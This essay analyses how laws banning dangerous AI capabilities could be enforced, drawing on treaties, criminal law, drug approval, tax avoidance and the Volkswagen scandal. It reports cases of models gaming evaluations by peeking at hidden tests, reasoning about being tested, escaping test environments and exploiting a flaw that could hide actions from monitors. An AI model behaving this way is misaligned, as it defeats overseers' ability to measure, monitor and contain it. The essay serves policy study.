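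More exact wording would have made little difference. Tonnes of anthrax prepared for use in weapons had no peaceful justification, and the Soviet officials who hid the programme surely knew that. Other governments had no right to enter the laboratories and take samples. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets.

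### What carries over to AI

The chemical and biological weapons conventions use similar wording for their central bans. The main difference is that only the chemical convention has inspections. By 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Soviet Union, a member of the biological convention, ran an enormous illegal weapons programme for well over a decade. Inspection therefore seems to matter more than how precisely a ban is worded, but the evidence is thin, because the Soviet programme began long before the chemical convention and germs are easier to hide than thousands of tonnes of nerve agent.

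Inspection can also fail, as it did in Iraq, which pursued a nuclear weapon in the 1980s while the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres companies chose to declare would have the same weakness.

These cases support Hernandez's demand for numbers, but outside the ban itself. Weapons treaties often leave the ban open-ended and use quantities to decide what governments must report and how often inspectors should visit. An AI law could likewise ban a dangerous outcome and use training compute to decide which projects to inspect.

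Open treaty wording, written to bind governments, can cause trouble when legislators copy it into criminal law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it found no clear sign that Congress had meant the law to cover such an ordinary local crime.

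A purpose test would suit some precursor capabilities better than others. A hospital's security contractor might lawfully use a model that can break into computers, while a criminal gang could not. The number of copies would matter too, since the contractor would struggle to justify running 100,000 at once. But purpose is a poor test for superintelligence. Sarin in a secure laboratory does nothing until somebody releases it, whereas supporters of a ban fear that a superintelligence could escape control even if its owner meant only to cure cancer.

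The physical differences between weapons and AI models are harder to overcome. If 100 kg of plutonium enters a plant and inspectors can find only 92 kg, someone must explain the missing 8 kg. But a thief can copy an AI model without removing anything. Chemists can identify a nerve agent from a tiny sample, but no laboratory can determine everything a model can do from its weights. A model can also gain abilities after an inspection if someone trains it further or connects it to better tools.

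Inspectors could still count chips, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes, but an AI model is more like anthrax than plutonium. It can be copied, and the hardware it runs on has legitimate uses, just as a small sample of anthrax can be used to grow more with equipment that also makes vaccines.

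## Whether a dangerous capability can be proved before it does harm

No laboratory can list an AI model's abilities by examining its internal numbers, so a prosecutor enforcing a capability ban needs other evidence that a system could do something it may never have done.

### Offences that are complete before anyone is hurt

Courts often convict people before any harm has happened, usually because prosecutors have something easier to prove. In England, people are guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit a crime and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man went into a school's lavatory block with a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached a pupil. By that reasoning, a company that had only written plans for a superintelligence and ordered the chips might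 not have done enough for an attempt, but one that had started training probably would have.

Endangerment offences punish people for creating a risk. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over a cooling system that could have spread Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors had to prove that the public faced a possible danger, but not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. Under the Act used in that case, an employer that has exposed people to a risk is guilty unless it proves that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk.

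Possession offences depend on what a person has and sometimes on why they have it. Under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, prosecutors must show that someone knowingly had an explosive in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion about its purpose. The accused must then show that the purpose was lawful.

Licensing offences need the least proof of all.

| Legal method | What prosecutors would prove about an AI developer | Evidence of the capability they would need |
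|---|---|---|
| Attempt | It meant to build the banned system and had gone beyond preparation | None |
| Endangerment | Its work exposed people to a possible danger | Enough to show that the danger was possible |
| Possession | It had a system with the banned capability | Full proof |
| Licensing | It trained or released a system without permission | None, if training compute decides who needs a licence |

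A ban on having a capability works like a possession offence, so it depends heavily on capability evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do).

### Three measurements of one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

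METR (2026) detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

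Suppose a law banned every model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| How testers score cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict from the estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
| They leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Banned |

A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, and both of METR's intervals include 24 hours. With either interval, the side that had to prove its case would lose. A prosecutor could not show that the time horizon was above 24 hours, because it might be as low as 5 or 13 hours, and a developer could not show that it was below 24 hours, because it might be as high as 40 or 11,400 hours.

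Legislators could choose the scoring method in advance, but each choice has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a developer benefits from a model that steals answers to tasks it could have done honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it has not done, although stealing the answer may show some skill at hacking, which the American bill lists as a precursor. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

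The invented limit is also beyond the range that the test can measure well. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person at least 16 hours. A four-hour limit would be much easier to apply, because all three estimates and the lower ends of both intervals are above it. But it would also ban Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had measured at 16 hours or more, and probably weaker models that nobody considers dangerous.

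Police allow for small measurement errors by leaving a margin above the legal limit. In England they generally do not prosecute drivers with less than 40 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, although the limit is 35. A similar margin would not work for the 24-hour limit, because the top of METR's wider interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

METR still judged from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. A regulator could reasonably rely on that kind of expert judgement when deciding which projects to examine, but a criminal court would want to know how often such judgements are wrong.

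### When the test set-up changes the answer

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. A model plays them through a harness, the software that shows it each position and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. These features affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the one that used OpenAI's features.

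These scores show why it matters that the first summary by Sanders and Casar includes the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit". Suppose the forbidden ability were scoring 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would not exhibit it with the standard harness, but anyone with access to OpenAI's memory features could get that score from it without changing the model's internal numbers, which is surely an easy modification. Without the phrase about modification, whether Astra fell under the ban would depend on which harness the tester chose.

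OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. A regulator could adopt that as a minimum so that tests resemble the products people use.

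But customers may get more out of a model than its developer does. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. A court should want someone else to repeat the test, since this is a vendor's claim about its own software. If the claim is right, most of the model's measured ability came from software that Anthropic, its developer, did not write.

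The testers' budget would matter too. Astra's best runs with the two harnesses cost about $26,000 and $19,000, so an agency that gave its testers $10,000 could not have paid for either.

A near-perfect score also does not show what the model can do outside the test. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Strong results can also overstate a model's ability. In testimony published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. His research group showed that an average player could beat them with an unusual style that would not have troubled a human opponent.

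### Why a failed test proves little

A test can show that a model has a capability much more firmly than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it clearly can break into that computer. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have used a poor harness or given it too little time.

Simple probability shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each attempt, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

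(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that fails all of 1,000 test attempts could still have a success rate of about three in 1,000. If users made a million similar attempts, it might succeed 3,000 times. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million attempts without a success, and the result would cover only the kinds of attempt the testers had thought of.

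Models may also behave differently when they are tested, and METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation.

These limits would affect what evidence a jury hears. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), American federal judges decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury. They consider, among other things, whether other scientists can test the method and how often it gives wrong answers. They would probably admit a video of a model breaking into a computer under controlled conditions, but they might exclude an estimate that its own authors call unreliable.

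The defence would also ask who controlled the evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and its post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law that relied on such tests would need to give evaluators access to models and the right to report their findings.

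Defendants would want to see the test questions too, and developers could train later models on any that became public. OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws because it feared "contamination", meaning that Astra might have seen the older answers in training. Courts could protect the questions with confidentiality orders, as they do with trade secrets, but evaluators would still need a steady supply of new ones.

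### Tegmark's comparison with drug approval

If officials cannot prove that a system is dangerous, they could instead require its developer to prove that it is safe. Max Tegmark proposed this in his debate with Dean Ball, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his model. A drug company runs clinical trials to measure a drug's benefits and side effects. Experts with no financial interest in the drug then decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

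In the transcript from Shapira, Tegmark argues that this spares officials from having to predict every danger or list forbidden ingredients. If a new antibiotic contained lead, its maker would struggle to show that the lead was safe and would look for a version without it. AI developers would likewise choose their own designs, as long as they could convince the regulator.

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He described it as an American disaster, but most of the victims were in other countries. The FDA had refused to approve the drug because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the company's evidence of safety. The true history helps Tegmark's case, because Kelsey did not have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. If she had needed to, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States.

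Ball said that this was a licensing system rather than a ban. He also argued that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check positive claims about an aeroplane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a particular standard. They do not require the manufacturer to prove that the aeroplane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that people can use for almost anything.

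Tegmark replied that the government could set a numerical target and let companies work out how to meet it. He said that builders of nuclear reactors must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate this because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model, and it is not clear what would count as a part.

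Drug approval doesn't prove the absence of harm either. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the same arithmetic shows that it could still occur in about one patient in 1,000. Regulators accept that uncertainty partly because they can act later. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A superintelligence that had escaped human control, however, might be impossible to withdraw.

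### Russell's behavioural red lines

Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, also says companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is hard to define for AI (Handelsblatt, 2026). Safety is fairly simple to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. A general AI system has so many uses that nobody could list all the ways it might do harm.

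He therefore proposes "behavioural red lines", a short list of things an AI system must never do. His examples include copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. According to China Daily, he thinks governments can reasonably require developers to show before release that a system will not cross these lines. In his 2023 testimony he proposed removing systems from the market if they broke basic safety requirements.

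Russell and eight colleagues set out the idea in more detail in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They wrote that a good red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. It should also be demanding enough that a company could not comply just by filtering the model's answers. Developers might submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, and the strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof.

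The group admitted that some of its examples fell short. Whether a model has given effective advice on a weapon depends on what the user intends and already knows. An explanation of how bacteria grow might help a novice but not a microbiologist.

Unlike a capability ban, red lines forbid a system to do something, so a model that could break into computers but reliably refused to would be lawful under them. Astra shows how hard it would be to prove that reliability. OpenAI says the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 85 of every 1,000 such requests still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI has further safeguards, including separate software that looks for misuse, and a regulator would have to judge all of them together.

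In a separate test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the original evaluation, without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but if there had been 100 tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with an underlying rate of up to 3%.

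Russell himself says that compliance is possible in principle but "very difficult" in practice, because nobody understands how these systems work (quoted in Sinha, *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*).

### The objection that an unprovable condition is a permanent ban

If nobody can prove that a superintelligence is safe, a law that requires such proof in effect bans superintelligence permanently. Ball also points out that researchers must build much of a system to learn whether it is safe, so a developer would need permission to gather the evidence required to get permission.

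Russell says his position is not a ban. He told Handelsblatt that a recent letter calling for a halt to AGI was not meant as a demand for one, because it would allow development once scientists were convinced AGI was safe and the public accepted it. In Sinha's interview he said the moratorium could be very short, and that anyone who developed safe AGI tomorrow should go ahead. In September 2026 he called for "a barrier across the track" that a company could cross only by demonstrating safety, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

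How permanent the barrier is depends on how much risk Russell would accept. He has suggested that the acceptable probability of human extinction is presumably zero, a standard no evidence could meet. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he has also compared AI with European nuclear plants, which he says must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. That limit is above zero, but it is a thousand times stricter than Tegmark's figure for reactors. The two men may have had different kinds of failure in mind.

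Repeated testing could not show that the risk of extinction is as low as one in 10 million, because nobody can run 30 million trials of a system that might kill everyone. The proof would have to come from understanding how the system works. Russell says he and his colleagues have developed a theoretical framework for provably beneficial AI. If it succeeds, a developer could one day meet his condition with a different kind of system from today's. For models built by today's methods, which he says nobody understands, the critics are probably right that the condition amounts to a ban.

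Drug law suggests a way around Ball's problem, because it lets a company make a new drug and give it to a few volunteers before anyone has proved it safe enough to sell. An AI law could similarly let licensed researchers build stronger systems in isolation. But AI researchers may not have the control that drug testers have over a dose. The break-in at Hugging Face began with models in a test that OpenAI had believed was contained. The exception would be reasonable for systems slightly stronger than existing ones, but much harder to defend for a superintelligence.

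Many supporters would accept a permanent ban if nobody ever found a way to make superintelligence safe. Legislators should at least decide whether they want that. If they want a licensing system, they need to state how much risk is acceptable and what evidence officials will accept, because otherwise applicants could not know how to succeed.

### What "cannot rule out" would mean in law

OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

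On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not say whether Astra had reached that level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that, after internal tests and expert assessments, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

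By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. During the test built from recent flaws, the model had found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it had also escaped a well-protected browser and taken control of the underlying computer, and had gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

If a law had banned models at the Critical level, the result of a case about Astra between 7 August and 1 September would have depended entirely on who had the burden of proof. A prosecutor who had to prove that Astra had the capability would have lost, because "cannot rule out" falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. OpenAI would have lost on the same evidence if it had to prove that Astra lacked the capability. After 1 September, OpenAI would probably have lost either way.

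OpenAI then decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. Tegmark's system would have left that judgment to independent experts. A ban on the capability itself would have applied regardless of the safeguards.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer is much easier to justify when the penalty is a delay than when it is prison. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. English courts sometimes let Parliament shift part of that burden to the defendant. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords accepted that a man who was drunk in charge of a car could be required to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. But prosecutors had proved that he was over the limit, and he knew his own plans better than they did, whereas an AI developer may know no better than the prosecutor what its model can do.

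A procedure in British safety law would suit this kind of doubt. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious injury can stop it immediately with a prohibition notice, which the company can appeal. One inspector closed the stairs to the helideck of a Chevron installation in the North Sea because they looked dangerously corroded. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal could use the later test results to cancel the notice. An AI inspector with the same power could have stopped work on Astra on 7 August, and the tests that OpenAI ran over the next three weeks would have supported the decision.

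## Whether firms would comply or work around the ban

An inspector's notice would have stopped work on Astra only if OpenAI had obeyed it. Large companies usually obey official orders, but a ban on superintelligence would require some of them to give up their main goal and a great deal of money. A company might break the ban in secret, or look for a lawful way to build nearly the same thing, perhaps in another country.

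### When breaking the law pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about profit will obey a law if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that officials catch and convict it, F is the penalty, and G is what it would gain by breaking the law.

Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from a forbidden model, and investigators discover half of such projects and win 60% of the cases they bring. The chance of conviction is then 30%, so the penalty must be more than $10 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $33 billion, to deter the company. If the company expected to pay five years later and discounted future costs at 10% a year, the penalty would have to be more than about $54 billion.

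The EU's maximum fine of 7% of turnover would come to about $4.6 billion for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue. That would not deter the company even if it were certain to be fined. With a 30% chance of conviction, the fine would have to exceed half its annual revenue to deter it.

| Chance of conviction | Penalty needed to outweigh a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion |
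| 30% | $33 billion |
| 60% | $17 billion |
| 90% | $11 billion |

Advisers do make such calculations. In 1998 a partner at the accounting firm KPMG considered whether to register a tax shelter with the US tax authorities, as the law appeared to require. In a memo that Senate investigators later published, he estimated that an average sale would bring in $360,000 in fees and risk at most $31,000 in penalties. KPMG did not register the shelter. His estimate included only the penalties for failing to register, however, and in 2005 the firm admitted wrongdoing over this and other shelters and agreed to pay $456 million to avoid prosecution.

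### What the calculation leaves out

Prison may deter executives more than fines that the company can pay with its shareholders' money. An executive who would risk $5 billion of that money may refuse a 30% chance of ten years in prison. Customers, lenders and employees may also abandon a company that breaks the law, whatever the court decides.

Rivalry, however, can strengthen the incentive to break the ban. Suppose the same company would lose $20 billion of business if a competitor built the forbidden model first. If it trusts the competitor to obey, breaking the ban is still worth $10 billion. If it expects the competitor to cheat, breaking the ban is worth $30 billion, and at a 30% chance of conviction the penalty would have to be $100 billion to deter it. Firms' expectations about whether their competitors will comply can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

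The model also assumes that companies don't care about the purpose of the law, but some AI developers do. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased AI model escaped its test environment. No law required this. Two weeks later, MeriTalk quoted Sanders's office as saying that none of the big companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. That was unfair to OpenAI, though the pause was short.

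In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

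OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a developer will give up some time to repair a fault it has just found. It is weak evidence of whether a developer would stop permanently, because the delay was about 3% of a year and OpenAI decided when to end it. Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

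Companies have also weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its new policy does not commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

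These changes fit the example of the two rivals. Both companies seem more willing to stop if others stop too, and a law that bound everyone would remove their main reason for carrying on. But this would only work if each company believed that officials would enforce the law against its competitors, including those in China. A company that doubted this would be in the same position that led Anthropic to change its policy.

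### Avoidance in tax law

A company may comply with a law but still defeat the law's purpose. Lawyers call this avoidance, and most of the experience with it comes from tax. Tax codes create an incentive for avoidance because two transactions with nearly the same economic result can be taxed very differently. For example, a foreign builder may owe local tax only if its building site lasts more than 12 months. To avoid the tax, it can put up the same building under two eight-month contracts, one of them signed through a subsidiary.

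AI developers could work around a compute threshold in much the same way. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, one company in a group could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and pass it to a sister company, which would train it with another 9 × 10²⁴. The finished model would have had 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither company would have exceeded the threshold.

Legislators can write a rule against a particular workaround. Aoyama, in *A Japanese Response to the OECD’s Base Erosion and Profit Shifting Project*, describes a 2018 Japanese reform under which officials add two building contracts together if a company split them mainly to get around a time limit. An AI law could likewise let officials add together training runs that contribute to one model. But Aoyama notes that targeted rules usually arrive late, and that the people who design and sell a scheme can make large profits before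 then.

A general anti-avoidance rule covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet. Britain adopted one in 2013 that lets officials cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement if using it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The rule deliberately uses "reasonable" twice, so that a scheme is lawful if a reasonable person could defend it, even if officials dislike it. Officials must also consult an independent panel before applying the rule. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel concluded that it was not reasonable for a company to reward employees with gold bullion to avoid tax on their pay.

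American courts developed a similar principle from *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a new company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it three days later. Each step followed the tax code's provisions on reorganising a business, but the Supreme Court held that there had been no real reorganisation. In 2010 Congress put the resulting "economic substance" doctrine into statute. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the transaction, and good faith is no defence.

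The evidence that these rules work is mixed. The British panel has agreed with the tax authority in nearly every case it has published, and fewer people now use the packaged schemes that were common in the 2000s. But in 2014 Parliament also let officials collect disputed tax before a case ends, which removed much of the benefit of a doubtful scheme, so the decline can't be attributed to the general rule alone. In the United States, KPMG sold its shelters even though the courts had been applying *Gregory* for more than 60 years.

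Countries with older general anti-avoidance rules have had to strengthen them. Canada adopted one in 1988 and revised it in June 2024 (Imamura 2026, *カナダにおける GAAR改正と判例の動向*). Australia added a provision in 2015 that requires officials to show only that saving tax was one of a scheme's principal purposes, where previously they had to show it was the dominant one. Nagato (2017), in *A General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR) and the Rule of Law in Japan*, notes that Australia aimed this provision specifically at multinationals rather than widening its vague general rule. He adds that Britain never meant its rule to stop multinationals from shifting profits abroad, which is the kind of avoidance Hernandez had in mind.

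An anti-avoidance clause would be harder to use in a criminal AI law than in tax law. When a tax authority cancels a scheme, the taxpayer usually has to pay what others already pay, plus a penalty. A developer facing 20 years in prison for an arrangement that followed the letter of the statute would have a strong argument that the law didn't give fair notice. The new American department could avoid this problem by using the clause only to decide who needs a licence. It could tell the two sister companies that it regards their training as one run, and prosecutors could bring charges if they continued without a licence.

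### Whether unclear lines deter companies in Japan

A Tokyo lawyer recommended the ambiguous lines of Japan's National Tax Agency to Hernandez. The lawyer thought a treaty against weapons that might end humanity would have a strong chance of success if it were enforced the same way. If so, vagueness could be an advantage in a ban.

Scholars confirm part of this. Thomas's *Japan*, a commentary for tax practitioners, describes short statutes, official circulars that fill in the gaps, and examiners with considerable discretion. In some situations, including those involving family companies and corporate restructuring, Japanese law also lets the agency disregard transactions that improperly reduce tax. Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026) suggests that the ultimate test of avoidance may be whether a transaction makes the tax burden unfair, which is a very open standard.

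But the agency cannot ignore the text of the law. Article 84 of the Japanese constitution allows new taxes only by law, and Japan is one of the few rich countries with no general anti-avoidance rule. The government considered adopting one in 1962 but dropped the idea, mainly because the public did not want tax officials to have that much discretion. Aoyama reports that courts have frequently ruled against the agency when it relied on a law's purpose or on the economic substance of a deal.

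| Case | What the taxpayer did | Who won in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tax credits, 2005 | A bank used its spare tax credits to absorb tax that foreign investors would otherwise have paid | Tax agency |
| Takefuji, 2011 | A wealthy couple's son moved to Hong Kong before they gave him valuable shares | Taxpayer |
| IBM, 2015 | A holding company sold shares back to its own subsidiary and booked a loss of more than ¥400 billion | Taxpayer |
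| Yahoo Japan, 2016 | The company bought a business with large unused losses and merged with it | Tax agency |
| Universal Music, 2022 | A Japanese subsidiary borrowed from its own group and deducted the interest | Taxpayer |

The Takefuji case is the clearest test of the lawyer's claim. Gift tax applied to people who lived in Japan, so the son moved to Hong Kong in 1997, counted his days in Japan on the advice of tax specialists, received the shares in December 1999, and moved back a year later. The agency demanded ¥116 billion plus penalties, partly because he had meant to avoid the tax. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him, saying that his motive did not change where he had lived and that the legislature should deal with the loophole, as it had already begun to do.

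In the IBM case, the agency had collected ¥120 billion in taxes and penalties. The Japan Times' *Government appeals IBM tax refund* (2014) quotes the Tokyo District Court as finding no abuse of the tax law. The government appealed and lost. In the Universal Music case, Deloitte's *Supreme Court rules in favor of taxpayer in “debt push down” case* reports that the judges accepted saving tax was probably one purpose of the arrangement, but found that it made economic sense as a whole.

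The agency does win when a specific clause supports it and the transaction looks artificial. Yahoo Japan needed a senior officer on its merger partner's board to qualify for tax relief, so its chief executive became vice-chairman there about three months before the merger and did almost nothing in the job. The Supreme Court called this an abuse, even though it met the written conditions, because it was abnormal and had no reasonable business purpose. The boundary of what counts as abuse is still unsettled. Imamura argues that the Tokyo High Court, in a similar case in July 2025, cited the *Yahoo* decision but applied a substantially different test.

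The lawyer was therefore right that officials have discretion, but they don't have the final say. These sources don't measure whether the uncertainty makes Japanese companies more cautious. Aoyama thinks combining targeted rules with broader clauses has worked well so far, but that sophisticated schemes can still get through. An AI authority would probably need the same combination, and courts could still overrule its decisions.

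### Volkswagen's defeat device

Companies sometimes present an illegal product as compliant. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars it sold in the United States from 2008 to 2015. Each car had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxide emissions, which for the Jetta was 0.07 grams per mile.

Regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. At 40 times the limit, a Jetta would have emitted 2.8 grams per mile, more than twice what American law had allowed diesel cars in the 1990s.

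The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the problem by accident. It wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected tests of American models to prove it. In 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit three cars with portable emissions equipment and drive them on ordinary roads. They drove a Volkswagen Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

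The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested some of the updated cars, and they still polluted too much. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results, and in early September 2015 it admitted what the software did.

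The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced a parallel investigation by the California Air Resources Board. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 590,000 in the United States. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, together about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. It also agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners.

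The law that Volkswagen broke set a numerical limit on emissions, which the cars met whenever officials tested them, and also banned defeat devices. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* summarises the ban as forbidding any device that intentionally gets around the standards by "bypassing, defeating, or rendering inoperative" a required part of the emissions controls. Congress wrote the ban in 1990, nearly two decades before Volkswagen began selling these cars, and it does not mention software. Because the ban was defined by outcome, the government could use it to punish Volkswagen for cheating on the numerical limit, which was defined by specification.

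The numerical limit also mattered, because without it the engineers would not have known that the Passat's emissions were illegal. But the wording of a ban was not enough by itself. The European Union had banned defeat devices in similar terms since 2007, and about 8.5 million of the affected cars were on its roads. Even after its own scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, national authorities did not find Volkswagen's software.

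Volkswagen also seems to have misjudged the penalty. The company later said its lawyers had pointed to a 2014 settlement in which Hyundai and Kia paid $100 million, or about $91 a car, the largest of its kind until then. The legal maximum was $37,500 a car. Companies apparently estimate the penalty F from what regulators have imposed before, so a new AI department that started with small fines would weaken its own law.

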